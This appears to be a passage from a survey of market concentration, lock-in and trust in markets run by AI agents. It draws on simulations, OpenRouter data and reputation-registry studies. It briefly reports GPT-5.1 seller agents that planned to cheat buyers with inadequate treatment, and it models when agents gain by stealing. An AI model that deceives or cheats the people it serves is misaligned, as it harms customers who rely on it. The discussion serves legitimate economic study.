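| Qwen3 | 60.2 | 28.9 | 36.0 | 57.8 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 42.5 | 20.4 | 29.4 | 15.8 |
| Llama 3.3 | 27.7 | 13.3 | 5.6 | 4.6 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 27.6 | 13.2 | 11.6 | 12.0 |
| Grok 4.1 | 19.2 | 9.2 | 4.4 | 2.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 16.8 | 8.1 | 6.6 | 3.2 |
| GPT-OSS | 14.4 | 6.9 | 6.4 | 4.2 |
| HHI | | 1,800 | 2,430 | 3,789 |

A new competitor normally makes traffic less concentrated. If shares had followed the benchmark, the HHI would have fallen from about 1,910 in one scenario and 2,160 in the other to 1,800 in both. The HHI rose instead because users moved towards the strongest models by more than the difference in scores would predict.

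The results for DeepSeek don't support Kim and colleagues' suggestion that a concentrated market makes it hard for a new model to get the share its quality implies. DeepSeek ended 1.23 points below its benchmark-based share as a newcomer to the concentrated market, and 1.63 points below it as an established model in the other scenario. Llama, whose score was almost identical, had been in the concentrated market from the start but got only 4.6% of the requests, against DeepSeek's 12%.

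Qwen3's results are better evidence that an early start helps. It received 51.6% of requests in its first 100 steps when it started alongside the others, but only 36% when it joined late. It had one more competitor when it joined late, but that would explain only about 4 of the 16 points if shares followed the benchmark. The rest could be a real advantage or luck, since the paper reports no repeated runs and there were only ten users.

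These users also never saw each other's choices, so the simulation doesn't test the copying that the urn describes. Their early experiences were more like those of the thousand separate routers in the earlier example, some of which got stuck on the worse model after an unlucky start.

### What AI agents choose

Agents that have never interacted can still favour the same provider. *BiasBusters* (Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with ten groups of five online tools, where all the tools in a group could do the same job, such as forecasting the weather. Between 25% and 37% of each model's choices would have had to go to other tools to make the split even. Among the tools that convert addresses to coordinates, every model whose results are shown strongly preferred the same one. Across all ten groups, GPT-4.1 mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and the largest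 Qwen3 had similar favourites, though each came from a different developer.

Models' choices depended most on the tools' descriptions, especially how closely they matched the user's request. Models also favoured tools near the top of the list, especially when they had no strong preference. Selecting the tools that could do the job and then choosing one of them at random reduced the imbalance. Random choice does little harm if the tools are equally good, but it gives up the benefit of any difference in speed or reliability that the descriptions don't mention.

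Models' choices differ more for consumer products. In the mock shop of Allouah and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4 chose one Fitbit watch 45% of the time, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose it about 25% of the time. Some stapler brands got no sales. All three models chose more often from the top row, but GPT-4.1 favored the left column, Claude the middle two and Gemini the right side. A market with a mix of these shoppers would therefore be less concentrated than one with only one of them.

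The experiment probably exaggerates how concentrated real sales would be. The instructions said that the user had no particular requirements and asked for something suitable for a typical person. Real users mention a budget or a favourite colour, and Allouah and colleagues found that telling the agents to prioritise price made them much more sensitive to it. *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (2026) still expects agents to have more uniform tastes than people, because developers train them on overlapping data with similar methods and because the models tend to reproduce average preferences.

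During the study, Google replaced a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release. The products stayed the same, but one Fitbit model lost 25 percentage points of market share, a Kenmore washing machine lost almost 26, and the best-selling office lamp changed from Torchstar to Sunmory. For a seller, an update like this is as serious as losing a major customer, and it can happen overnight.

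Software tools show even larger changes. Ong and Vikati found near-monopolies in several categories, with Claude Code choosing GitHub Actions for 94% of automated testing and release set-ups and Stripe for 91% of payment systems. But in the JavaScript project, the database library Prisma fell from 79% of picks with Sonnet 4.5 to none with Opus 4.6, while the newer Drizzle rose from 21% to 100%. These figures are based on only about 15 answers per model, and the researchers work for a company that sells this kind of measurement. They also can't say whether a tool wins because it is better or because it appears more often in the training data.

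Shared preferences could make popular libraries still more popular through training data, because agents that favour a library write more public code with it and later models learn from that code. Blankenstein and colleagues confirmed one step of this loop when they trained a small model further on text about a single tool and the model's preference for that tool's provider grew. *The Impact of Configuring Agentic AI Coding Tools on Build-vs-Buy Decisions* (2026) cites a finding that eight models used popular libraries such as NumPy unnecessarily in about 45% of cases. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2025) found that agents used a broad range of libraries in real code changes, mostly following the usual practice in each programming language.

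Drizzle's rise shows that this loop doesn't always protect the incumbent. Prisma is three years older and had a long head start in public code, yet the newer model stopped choosing it. Newer models also use outside tools less. According to Amplifying's *What Fable Actually Chooses*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote its own code instead of naming a tool in 11% of picks, and Claude Fable 5 did so in 21.4%. This takes traffic away from dominant tool makers, but it makes the software depend more on the company that developed the model.

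### A freight market with AI buyers

All these experiments test choices one at a time, so a popular product never sells out or becomes more expensive. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) simulates a market where both can happen. Each day for 30 days, 50 AI agents each had one load of freight to send, and 20 trucking companies competed to carry the loads. Each agent saw the companies' prices, sizes and customer ratings and ranked its top three. The load went to the highest-ranked of the three with room left. If all three were full, nobody carried it and the buyer paid a penalty.

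On the first day, up to 76% of the agents put the same freight company first. For any given set of companies, agents running on small models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all had the same favourite. In one market it was the cheapest of the highly reliable companies, which made it a reasonable choice for any one buyer, but it could not carry everyone's freight.

The market then spread the traffic out. In the standard version, which used OpenAI's model, the three most popular companies had 79% of first choices on day one and 42% by the end, compared with 18% when a program chose at random. Capacity limits caused most of this spread, because a full company turned loads away and the next company on the list got them. Prices determined how quickly it happened. A company that received requests for three times its capacity raised its price by 20% for the next day. In one run, the favourite's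 price reached the maximum within 13 days and its share of first choices fell from 74% to about 12%. When prices responded only a fifth as fast, the favourite declined more slowly but ended up at about the same level.

The crowding helped new companies get the customers they needed to earn ratings, because agents that the favourite had turned away, or that wanted to save money, tried the cheap newcomers. One company started with a rating of 0.25 from four unlucky early reviews, although its true reliability was 0.90. It carried 81 loads and finished with a rating of 0.84. Newcomers wouldn't get this help in a market where the favourite never fills up, as with software that anyone can download.

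The adjustment left buyers worse off. The average price rose from 0.53 to 0.96, and buyer surplus, the value of the service minus its price, fell by half.

#### What reduced the crowding

Shorter lists of companies reduced concentration. When each agent using OpenAI's model saw a random selection of ten companies or fewer, the top three ended with between 26% and 31% of first choices. They had 40% when the list had 15 companies and 43% when it had all 20. Longer lists raised concentration mostly by showing the favourite to more agents, without making agents prefer it more strongly. If each list shows 3 of the 20 companies, the favourite appears on only 15% of lists, so at most 15% of agents can choose it.

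Buyers were also better off with shorter lists. This probably wouldn't hold in a market where providers differ greatly in quality and have plenty of capacity, because a short random list would often leave out the best provider.

The choice of model mattered, but mixing models had no clear effect. Agents using Anthropic's model stayed between 25% and 31% at every list length, while those using Google's reached 51%. When the buyers were split almost equally among all three models, the top three companies' share was 41%, compared with 46% in the ten standard runs. With only five mixed runs, that difference could be due to chance. A small true effect would not be surprising, since the models already had the same favourite.

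Showing agents how popular each company was didn't clearly increase concentration, and keeping the list in a fixed order made no clear difference. Ezaki and colleagues also tested a simple program that chose companies according to their past use, much like a Pólya urn with 20 colours and a fading memory. Its choices stayed close to random. Crowding in this market therefore seems to come much more from shared preferences than from popularity.

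The most effective change was to show how much capacity each company had left that day. This cut the top three's final share from 46% to 29% and raised buyer surplus from 0.19 to 0.41. The HHI of first choices on day one fell from about 3,100 to 1,100, so most of the crowding never happened. Trucks carried loads that would otherwise not have moved, so the buyers' gain didn't come only from the companies' profits.

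#### What the simulation leaves out

Replacing customer ratings with the companies' true reliability had no detectable effect on concentration. But in this design, an unreliable company got worse reviews and still delivered every load it accepted, so an agent that ignored reliability lost nothing. The result is very weak evidence about markets in which a bad provider loses the cargo.

The final shares also varied widely between runs, with the top three getting anywhere from 31% to 69%. Each run used a new set of companies and loads, and Ezaki and colleagues attribute about three quarters of the variation to those differences. To measure path dependence, the effect of early luck in the urn, they would have to run the same market many times.

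All 50 agents had nearly the same instructions and differed only in their priorities, such as low cost or reliability. Real companies would give their agents different contracts, tools and rules, so the researchers regard the crowding on day one as a worst case.

### When concentration harms users

High concentration can be good for users. In the simulation by Kim and colleagues, the average benchmark score of the models users chose, weighted by market share, is a rough measure of what users got. This average would have been 38 if shares had been proportional to the scores. It was 42 in the market with an HHI of 2,430 and 48 in the one with an HHI of 3,789. If everyone had used Qwen3, the average would have been 60 and the HHI 10,000. Shares proportional to quality leave most users with a model that isn't the best, though they may seem fair to providers.

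This holds only if the best provider stays good when everyone uses it. In the freight market, the favourite was a good choice for the first few buyers and a bad one for the rest. Language models can have the same problem when their hosts run short of chips.

Agents may also all judge providers by the wrong criterion. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) simulated markets in which buyers can't tell which treatment they need, as with car repairs. Copies of GPT-5.1 played both the buyers and the sellers. The AI buyers concentrated on a few sellers much more than human players in the same game did, and they paid lower prices. They looked mainly at price and paid little attention to whether a seller could profit from cheating. Sellers almost always planned to give the cheap treatment even when the problem needed the expensive one, unless their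 instructions told them to care about the buyers. A seller in such a market can therefore attract many customers with low prices and leave half of them with an unsolved problem.

If the providers are equally good, concentration doesn't immediately harm users. The five weather tools in a group would give much the same forecast, so concentration mainly hurts the four companies that get little traffic. Users are harmed later if those companies close and the remaining one raises its price or stops improving. Newcomers that could have been better may also never get enough requests to prove it.

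A router that sends some requests to providers at random can also be used to test whether quality explains the leader's share. It doesn't if rivals do just as well on those requests. If users leave after the leader raises its price or its answers get worse, the market can still correct itself, even at a high HHI. If they stay although a better offer exists, the expense or effort of switching may be keeping them there.

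## Switching costs and lock-in

A switching cost is what a user or agent loses by moving from one provider to another. The loss can be money, working time, stored data, or reliability until the new system runs smoothly. Lock-in means staying with a provider despite a better offer because the switching cost is too high. Some customers guard against it by multihoming, or using several competing providers at once.

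A customer is locked in if it stays with its current provider but would choose another if it were starting today, with no prompts, data or accounts to move. A customer that stays because the product is the best one is loyal rather than locked in, however long the relationship lasts.

A high market share doesn't prove lock-in. Claude Code could drop the once-dominant database library Prisma because nothing tied new projects to it. Existing projects that use Prisma are harder to switch, since someone would have to rewrite their database code. Conversely, a provider with 2% of the market may have locked in all its customers.

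### When switching pays

A customer gains by switching if

*g* × *T* > *S*,

where *g* is the gain per month, *T* is the number of months the customer expects to use the new provider, and *S* is the one-off cost of moving.

Fast progress can make customers less willing to switch models for a small improvement. Suppose a company pays $10,000 a month for a model that answers customers' emails, and a rival model does the job equally well for $8,000. Switching would cost $15,000, mostly for rewriting prompts and checking the new answers, which the company would recover in seven and a half months. If it expects to use the rival for a year, it would save $24,000 in fees and should switch. If it expects a much better model to replace both in five months, it would save only $10,000 and should stay.

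With the same numbers, lock-in lets a provider charge a customer that plans a year ahead up to $15,000/12, or $1,250, a month more than its rival does.

Large customers find it easier to leave, unless their moving costs are larger too. With a monthly bill of $100,000 and the same 20% discount, the company would recover the $15,000 in less than a month. With a monthly bill of $1,000, it would need more than six years. Customers can also pay to make later moves cheaper. If a set of automatic tests costs $20,000 and cuts the cost of each move from $15,000 to $3,000, it pays for itself by the second move.

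Michigan Public's *American AI is expensive. Some startups are turning to cheap Chinese models* (2026) reports that Lindy, a company with over two dozen employees, was spending more on Anthropic's models than on its payroll. It moved all its traffic to the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4, at about a tenth of the price. The decision was easy because, even if the entire staff had spent a month on nothing but the move, the savings would have covered their wages for that month in about five weeks.

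### The argument that agents will end lock-in

Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, in *The Coasean Singularity?*, expect AI agents to reduce transaction costs dramatically, because agents can search and negotiate for people. An optimist could go further and argue that lock-in will disappear:

1. Agents compare offers at almost no cost.
2. Common interfaces make providers interchangeable.
3. Demand therefore moves to the best offer.
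4. So no provider can hold users against their interest.

Agents can compare prices easily. Comparing quality takes more work, because price is a poor guide to it and the agent has to test each model many times. This is still cheap for tasks that a program can check, since 300 tests at ten cents each cost $30, but it is not cheap for legal work. Agents also need sellers to give them access. According to Rike and Buchanan (2026), in *AI to ROI News & Analysis*, United Airlines, eBay and other companies have moved to block AI agents.

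Common interfaces remove only part of the work of switching models. With OpenRouter, a developer can change models by changing a name in the request, but the new model may respond differently to the same prompt. A prompt tuned for months may contain a dozen corrections for one model's tendencies, and these can be useless or harmful with another. Coding agents should also reduce the work of switching, because they can rewrite the prompts and run the tests, but someone must still decide whether the new answers are good enough.

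Developers also build agent software around particular models. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) notes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet kept its customers on OpenRouter even though it cost $3 per million input tokens, compared with $1.25 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini also scored higher on a coding benchmark, at 72.9% compared with 60.4% for Claude without extended reasoning. Fradkin suggests that Claude may have worked better with particular coding tools, but it may also have had a strong brand or been better in ways the benchmark missed. Of these explanations, only the fit with coding tools would be a switching cost.

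A company that builds on one model also runs the risk that its supplier may start competing with it. The coding app Cursor relied largely on Anthropic's models when Anthropic released its own coding agent, Claude Code. Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers* reports that Cursor, Claude Code and Microsoft's GitHub Copilot now have roughly equal shares of the market for such tools, and together hold more than 70% of it.

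Stored memory may be the largest obstacle to switching personal agents. *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar, 2025) argues that an agent will serve its user much better after learning about them over perhaps years of interactions. A new agent would have to start again. In the switching condition, memory raises *S* every month, so an offer that would have persuaded the user to switch in the first month may not do so in the thirtieth.

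Reconnecting accounts makes switching agents tedious. Rike and Buchanan report that OpenAI's new ChatGPT Wallet lets its Dots agents make purchases. Someone who leaves such an agent has to set up payments again and give the new agent permission to use each connected service. Reconnecting 30 services at five minutes each would take two and a half hours. If the user values their time at $20 an hour, a new agent that costs $5 less a month would take ten months to make up for that time. An agent could do some of this work, but users have good reason not to let an unfamiliar agent handle their passwords and bank cards.

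Providers have an incentive to keep switching costs high. *Up the Stack* argues that AI companies risk selling an interchangeable commodity and are moving into business software partly to avoid this. Business software has had gross margins of 75% or more for decades, which the article attributes partly to high switching costs.

### Whether demand follows the best offer

Models on OpenRouter don't stay popular for long. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) found that the ten leading models of December 2025 had about 60% of token usage that month. The same ten had about 30% in September, and in February none of them had come out yet. Anthropic, Google and xAI each led the market at some point that year.

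Customers can switch models and still stay with the same developer. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, usage of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by almost as much as usage of the new model rose, while usage of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash barely changed. The same developer's next model is often the easiest to switch to because accounts and contracts carry over and prompts may need fewer changes. The pattern is consistent with switching costs that are low within a model family and higher between families, but it is equally consistent with a group of customers who just prefer Claude.

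Customers were also slow to take up cheaper models. Demirer and colleagues estimate that open models cost 87% less than closed ones, after adjusting for benchmark scores and some other features. The 2026 version in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, by Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis, uses only OpenRouter data and puts the difference at about 90%. Yet open models' share of usage was about 25% in both January and December 2025, though it reached 45% in August. The benchmarks may have missed real differences in quality, or customers may have worried about privacy and support, neither of which would be lock-in. Open models led OpenRouter's rankings by August 2026, so whatever held customers back was not permanent.

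*Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market*, a student paper by Lisk (2026), estimates where demand goes when a price rises. Lisk grouped each developer's models into flagship, balanced and value products because the prices of individual models hardly ever changed. When one product's price rises by 10%, usage of another product of the same type (both open or both closed) rises by about 1.3% on average, while usage of a product of the other type rises by less than 0.1%. Substitution within a type was about 15 times as strong as substitution between types, with a 95% confidence interval from 10 to 49.

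This suggests that an expensive closed model competes mainly with other closed models. But Lisk chose the open/closed split in advance, so the method can't show whether another division, such as coding models and cheap chat models, would matter more. It also can't distinguish customers who prefer closed models from those who want to switch but find it too expensive.

#### Using several providers

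The best data on individual firms come from Microsoft's Azure cloud. The share of firms there that used only one model in a given month fell from more than 75% in mid-2023 to slightly more than half in mid-2025. Most firms that used several models still sent over 90% of their usage to one of them, which Demirer and colleagues interpret as experimentation. By contrast, *Contested Ground* (2025), from the consultancy Charles River Associates, finds that businesses are working with multiple providers, and gives their past lock-in to earlier technologies as the likely reason.

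Both could be right, because the Azure figures count only the models a firm used on Azure. OpenAI's were the only widely used models there during that period, so a firm that used two probably got both from OpenAI. A firm that used GPT-4o through Azure and Claude through Amazon would have counted as using one. A backup that gets only 5% of the traffic can also be valuable, because it keeps the connection working and makes the firm's threat to leave believable.

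Fradkin found that usage was more mixed in the coding apps Cline and Roo Code, where Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the most popular model and Gemini 2.5 Pro a strong second. This doesn't quite show that users multihome, because an app can have a mix of models even if each user sticks to one.

#### Why OpenRouter's customers are not typical

Companies often join OpenRouter because they want to switch easily, so its data probably understate lock-in elsewhere. The customers are mainly app developers, many of them at young companies, and programming makes up nearly half of recent usage in the study by Demirer and colleagues. A few apps can also move the totals. In the week before 11 April 2025, Cline and Roo Code had 79% of the usage among the ten largest public apps in Fradkin's data, so a new default model in one of them could look like a market-wide shift in preferences.

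OpenRouter's own software chooses the host for many requests, partly by price, which may make customers seem more price-sensitive than they are. Turnover in the wider market is therefore probably lower. The loyalty on OpenRouter is more informative than the turnover there, because some customers stay even though leaving takes almost no technical work.

### Personal agents as gatekeepers

A provider that charges everyone the same price must keep it low enough to retain customers who can leave, so customers who can't leave may get a fair deal too. Demirer and colleagues found that closed models mostly kept their launch prices, so there is no sign in the listed prices that developers attracted customers with low prices and then raised them. But the price of GPT-4-level performance fell about a thousandfold in two years, so a customer who stayed with an old model at an unchanged price paid a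 growing premium over the alternatives.

Personal agents could weaken this protection. In *The Next Big Tech Monopoly Could Be Your Personal AI Agent*, Colville (2026) warns that a dominant agent company would know enough about its users to set individual prices. It could also charge merchants high commissions and favour the sellers that pay it. The article presents the case made in *Same Gatekeepers, New Gateway*, a November 2026 report from the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies. The concern is that Google, Microsoft and Meta can connect their agents to products people already use. Colville lists 29 such products for Google and 18 for Microsoft, many of which steer users towards the company's other services.

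This exposes a gap in the optimistic argument that agents will reduce lock-in. An agent may make it effortless to change hotels, shops and insurance companies, but its maker has a strong incentive to make the agent itself hard to replace. Users could then switch easily between other providers while staying locked in to the company whose agent chooses them.

Kapoor and colleagues propose "agent advocates", which would act only for their users and run on the user's own hardware or in an encrypted private cloud. The user would keep the advocate's memory and could change the model that reads it. To make this possible, they call for public access to computing power and to capable models that the platforms don't own, open standards for interoperability and safety, and rules that stop platforms from shutting out competitors. Users would probably also have to pay for the service directly, since an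 advocate couldn't earn money by favouring advertisers.

Kapoor and colleagues accept that users may like the convenience of an integrated agent from a platform they already know. Such an agent can read the calendar, email and maps without setup, and one company is responsible when something fails. Security is another reason for platforms to limit outside agents' access. Claw Times, which covers the open agent software OpenClaw, mentions 341 malicious add-ons designed to steal user data. Amazon argued in its lawsuit over Comet, the browser agent from the AI company Perplexity, that the agent put users' data at considerable risk. The Open Markets Institute replies that a neutral body could certify agents' security, so that platforms couldn't use safety as a pretext to exclude competitors. That seems a good answer for shops, where an agent needs only limited access, but certification is harder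 for an agent that can read every message on a phone.

*The DMA Meets the New Intermediaries*, a paper from the International Center for Law & Economics, doubts that AI markets will follow the path of earlier platforms. It argues that network effects are weak, since a person gains little when others use the same model, and that OpenAI and Anthropic succeeded although the large technology companies had far more data. This is a good reason not to assume that one firm will win. But an agent's memory of a user ties that user to it whether or not anyone else uses the agent. The major companies' personal agents have been on the market only since mid-2026, so few users have the years of memory needed to test either side's prediction.

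### Portability and common protocols

Portability, the ability to take data to another provider, makes it easier to leave an agent. Language models make data easier to move, because a new agent can read old conversations in almost any format. At $1 per million input tokens, roughly the average on OpenRouter in 2025, an agent could read five million tokens of history for $5. The main obstacles are that the old provider may not hand over the history, and that the history doesn't include everything the old agent inferred about its user. It also doesn't transfer the old agent's permission to use other services.

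In *Protocols and Power*, Moure, O'Reilly and Strauss (2025) call for platforms such as Gmail, Slack and Facebook to give authorised AI applications both read and write access. With read access, an agent can find a free evening for a dinner in the user's calendar, but it needs write access to add the dinner and email the guests. Write access would let competing agents offer the same service as a platform's own agent, but it would also let a malicious agent send emails in the user's name.

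Common protocols cut costs for businesses, which otherwise have to build a separate connection for each type of agent. PYMNTS's *AI Competitors Team to Prevent Agentic Fragmentation* (2026) reports that rival AI companies are now jointly writing protocols for agents. The danger is that users become locked in to the protocol, even though they can later change providers.

Suppose a thousand companies use protocol A, and each gets one point of value for every other company it can reach. Protocol B gives 1.5 points per company reached. If everyone moved, everyone would gain 50%, but a company that moved alone could reach nobody. When a fraction *x* of the companies use B, moving is worthwhile only if 1.5*x* > 1 − *x*, so more than 40% must already have moved. Companies can lower the risk by supporting both protocols for a while, or by using software that translates between them.

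If everyone builds on today's two dominant protocols, which suit agents with a single owner, it may become harder to introduce a protocol for agents with different owners. Lock-in to an open protocol is still less dangerous than lock-in to a company. If no one owns the protocol, no one can raise its price. The main risk is then that it stops improving.

### Competition law

The EU has the most detailed rules. Its Digital Markets Act (DMA) places duties on the largest platforms, which it calls gatekeepers. According to *Is the DMA Ready for Agentic AI?*, a gatekeeper that controls an operating system must let users uninstall its agent unless the agent is essential, and must give other companies' agents the same access to the device's features as its own agent has. If the EU also designates the agent as a virtual assistant, browser or search engine, the gatekeeper must show users a choice of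 agents. ICLE cites the interoperability measures that the European Commission has already imposed on Google's Android as evidence that the law is dealing with these concerns.

The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) doesn't automatically cover a company whose only large service is an AI agent. To be covered, the agent must fit one of the law's existing categories, which lawmakers wrote without AI specifically in mind. In its first review of the law, the European Commission has asked whether these categories need to change. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) prefers a separate framework for AI and warns that acting too early could discourage innovation.

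Authorities can act faster with interim measures, temporary orders issued during an investigation. Claw Times reports that the Italian competition authority and the European Commission used them after Meta blocked rival AI assistants from WhatsApp. Brazil's authority has also been quick to use them against platforms, according to the Open Markets Institute's *Brazil To Remain Leader in Regulating Big Tech After Lula Victory* (2026).

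The US Justice Department tried to extend the remedies in its search case against Google to cover AI. According to Suarez and Berger's *Agentic AI*, it cited Google's plan to make Gemini the "primary agent" in Chrome, and the judge seemed sceptical. The September 2025 ruling nevertheless barred Google from making exclusive deals to distribute the Gemini app. *AI Neutrality* (2026) proposes a broader rule, modelled on net neutrality, for companies that sell access to their models. This would protect businesses such as Cursor, but it wouldn't help a person move years of memory to a new agent.

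Competition law also has trouble with platforms that were never open. Meta attracted attention by closing WhatsApp to assistants that had been using it, but a platform that never lets rivals in can keep them out without being investigated. Lawfare argues that antitrust law corrects only the abuses of monopolies, while refusing access is common practice across the industry. If most companies refuse, users cannot switch to a more open platform, even though none of those companies is a monopoly. Only a general right of access that applies to small companies as well as gatekeepers would cover them all.

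## Trust and reputation among agents

An agent that can switch providers freely still has to decide whether to rely on one it has never used. Trust is the willingness to rely on another system without being certain how it will behave. The hotel-booking agent trusts a hotel's agent if it pays today for a room its user won't see until next month.

Trust is collective when many agents use the same signal, such as a rating, a leaderboard or a list of approved providers, to decide whom to trust. Sharing a signal saves each agent from doing its own checks. But an error in the signal misleads every agent that uses it, and an attacker may be able to deceive them all by corrupting that one signal.

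### What trust can rest on

A reputation is a record of past conduct that others use to decide whom to deal with. Building one takes little extra effort because ordinary business produces the record, and it can cover qualities that are hard to specify in advance, such as whether a hotel is pleasant. But a good reputation doesn't guarantee good conduct in the future, and a hotel with a thousand good reviews can still cheat its next guest.

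Proof concerns the job itself rather than the seller's history, so even a stranger can supply it. A program can check that code passes its tests, a second computer can repeat a calculation, and special hardware can certify which software it ran. Many jobs have no such check, though, and proof that a particular model wrote some legal advice doesn't show that the advice is good.

A seller who posts a deposit hands money to a third party and forfeits it for cheating. Deposits also work between strangers, but someone must be able to establish that the seller cheated, and honest sellers must tie up their money too.

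An identity check links an agent to a person or company that a customer can take to court. The check doesn't measure the agent's quality, but it makes it harder for whoever is responsible to disappear. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) argues that an agent's identity should go beyond a name or payment address to include its operator, its model or software version, its permitted tasks and evidence of its past behaviour. The version matters because an owner can replace the model behind an agent overnight, leaving ratings that describe the old model.

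### When cheating pays

A good reputation brings in business, so an agent that cheats loses future income. But customers also entrust a reputable agent with more money, which it can steal before starting again under a new name. In *Tempting the Agent*, Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026) analyse the choice between honesty and theft mathematically.

A simplified test, meant only as an illustration, shows the main comparison. Cheating pays if

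*G* − *K* > *π*(1 + *δ* + *δ*² + … + *δ*^*T*).

Here *G* is the gain from cheating, *K* is the cost of setting up a new identity, *π* is the honest profit per period, and *T* is the number of periods needed to rebuild the reputation. The discount factor *δ*, between 0 and 1, is the value today of a dollar earned one period later. The right-hand side is the profit the agent gives up, assuming it earns nothing while rebuilding its reputation and *π* per period afterward.

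Suppose an honest agent earns $10 per period and the discount factor *δ* is 0.95. If rebuilding a reputation takes 20 periods, cheating is profitable only when the gain minus the cost of a new identity exceeds about $132. If rebuilding takes 2 periods, the threshold falls to about $29. An agent that could steal $100 would therefore stay honest when rebuilding takes 20 periods, but when it takes 2, the agent would steal unless a new identity cost more than about $71.

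In the full model of Gatta and colleagues, a reputation has two parts, each scored from 0 to 1. Its level is how good the ratings are, and its maturity is how much recent evidence supports them. Five stars from three customers is a high level with low maturity. Customers give more business to agents with a higher level or maturity, and in the paper's numerical examples, the share of the maximum business an agent gets is the square root of the product of the two. An agent with a level of 0.9 and a maturity of 0.1 gets 30% of the maximum, which rises to 90% if its maturity reaches 0.9.

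Because the amount an agent can steal grows with its business, a better reputation can make cheating more tempting. Gatta and colleagues derive a condition for this when reputations change very slowly and there are no deposits. If an honest agent earns a fee *f* on each dollar of business, and a cheat can take a share *θ* of it, temptation grows with reputation when

*θ* > *f* / (1 − *δ*).

The right-hand side is the value of earning the fee forever. The paper's examples use a fee of 6% and let a cheat take 70%. If *δ* is 0.95, the fees are worth 1.2 times the business, so a better reputation gives the agent more reason to stay honest. If *δ* is 0.9, they are worth only 0.6 times the business, and each extra dollar customers entrust to the agent increases the temptation to cheat. In the model, *δ* is closer to 1 when customers arrive more often, so reputation is a weaker safeguard for an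 agent that seldom gets a job.

A deposit reduces what a cheat can keep. If *δ* is 0.9 and tying up money costs 3% per period, then by the paper's formula a deposit of about 14% of the business is enough for a better reputation to make cheating less attractive again.

But deposits can lead honest agents to invest less in the quality that attracts business, because extra business is worth less to them if they have to tie up money for it. Gatta and colleagues therefore recommend the smallest deposit that prevents cheating. If tying up money is expensive enough, a larger deposit can increase the temptation to cheat for agents with a lot of business. Under the paper's assumptions, though, it never makes cheating the better choice for an agent that would otherwise have stayed honest, at least when reputations barely change.

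The punishment also depends on how much of the reputation survives. Gatta and colleagues compare an agent that must start again from almost nothing with one that keeps its name and a damaged record. Cheating was generally worthwhile in fewer situations for the agent that had to start again. The punishment is especially weak when reputation is an average rating, since an agent with 1,000 perfect ratings still has 99.9% after one theft. A rating system could fix this by giving a proven theft far more weight than an ordinary bad review.

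### Cheap identities and the newcomer's problem

If new identities cost almost nothing, one owner can pose as many different customers. This is called a Sybil attack. A hotel owner could create 500 agents that each praise the hotel and criticise its rivals.

Requiring a purchase before each review gives limited protection against fake reviews, because sellers can buy from themselves through fake accounts. If a hotel owner creates 500 fake guests who each pay $100 for a room, and the marketplace takes 2%, the attack costs $1,000, since the other $49,000 returns to the owner.

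Customers can protect themselves from cheats who change their names by distrusting everyone without a record, but they then also distrust honest newcomers, whom they can't tell apart from cheats with new names. In the simplified test, raising *T* from 2 to 20 deters much larger thefts but makes every honest newcomer wait ten times as long for normal business. Friedman and Resnick named this problem in the title of their 2001 paper, *The social cost of cheap pseudonyms*.

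In the numerical examples of Gatta and colleagues, a new identity starts with 1% as much business as an agent with a perfect record. The unrated companies in the freight simulation got work largely because the favourite was at capacity. When the favourite has room, a refundable deposit or an identity check can help newcomers by giving customers a reason to trust them before they have ratings. But deposits favour newcomers with money, and identity checks exclude people who need to stay anonymous.

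### ERC-8004, a public registry for agents

ERC-8004 is a standard for recording agents' identities and reputations on Ethereum and compatible blockchains, which are shared databases that no single company controls. De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis proposed it in *ERC-8004* in August 2025, and it went live in January 2026. An updated version of *Web3 x AI Agents* (2025) counted 530,266 registrations on 16 blockchains by 1 September 2026.

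Ethereum's *ERC-8004* standard has three registries. The identity registry gives each agent a number and points to a file that describes its services. The reputation registry stores ratings from the agent's clients. The validation registry is for independent checks, such as by a validator who repeats the job and loses a deposit for a false report. The standard is designed for stronger checks as the stakes rise, from ordering a pizza to making a medical diagnosis.

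Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, examined every registration and rating on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated fakes | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
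| Rated agents left with no ratings once the flagged ones are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of manipulating a reputation | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

Most registrations are placeholders, so their number is a poor measure of how many agents are active. On Ethereum, 53% of registrations never pointed to a file, and the top 1% of wallets own 58.5% of the agents. Some of this concentration is harmless, because platforms register agents in bulk and then pass them on to users.

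The ratings have bigger problems. An early draft of the standard required an agent to authorise clients before they could rate it, but Ethereum conceded that fake accounts could still inflate reputations. The version now in use accepts ratings from anyone except the agent's owner or operators, and an owner can get around that rule by opening a second account.

Ratings also lack a common scale. Reviewers use the same field for marks out of 5, marks out of 100, yes-or-no answers and revenue in dollars. On Ethereum, some ratings labelled "review" are out of 5 and others are out of 100, so a 5 could be excellent or terrible.

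A simple average is also easy to manipulate, because the registry accepts enormous positive and negative numbers. If an agent has *n* ratings with an average of *m*, an attacker can move the average to any target *t* with a single rating of

(*n* + 1)*t* − *nm*.

The agent with the most ratings had 1,552 of them, averaging 99.9. Xiong and colleagues calculate that one rating of about −155,000 would bring its average down to 0.

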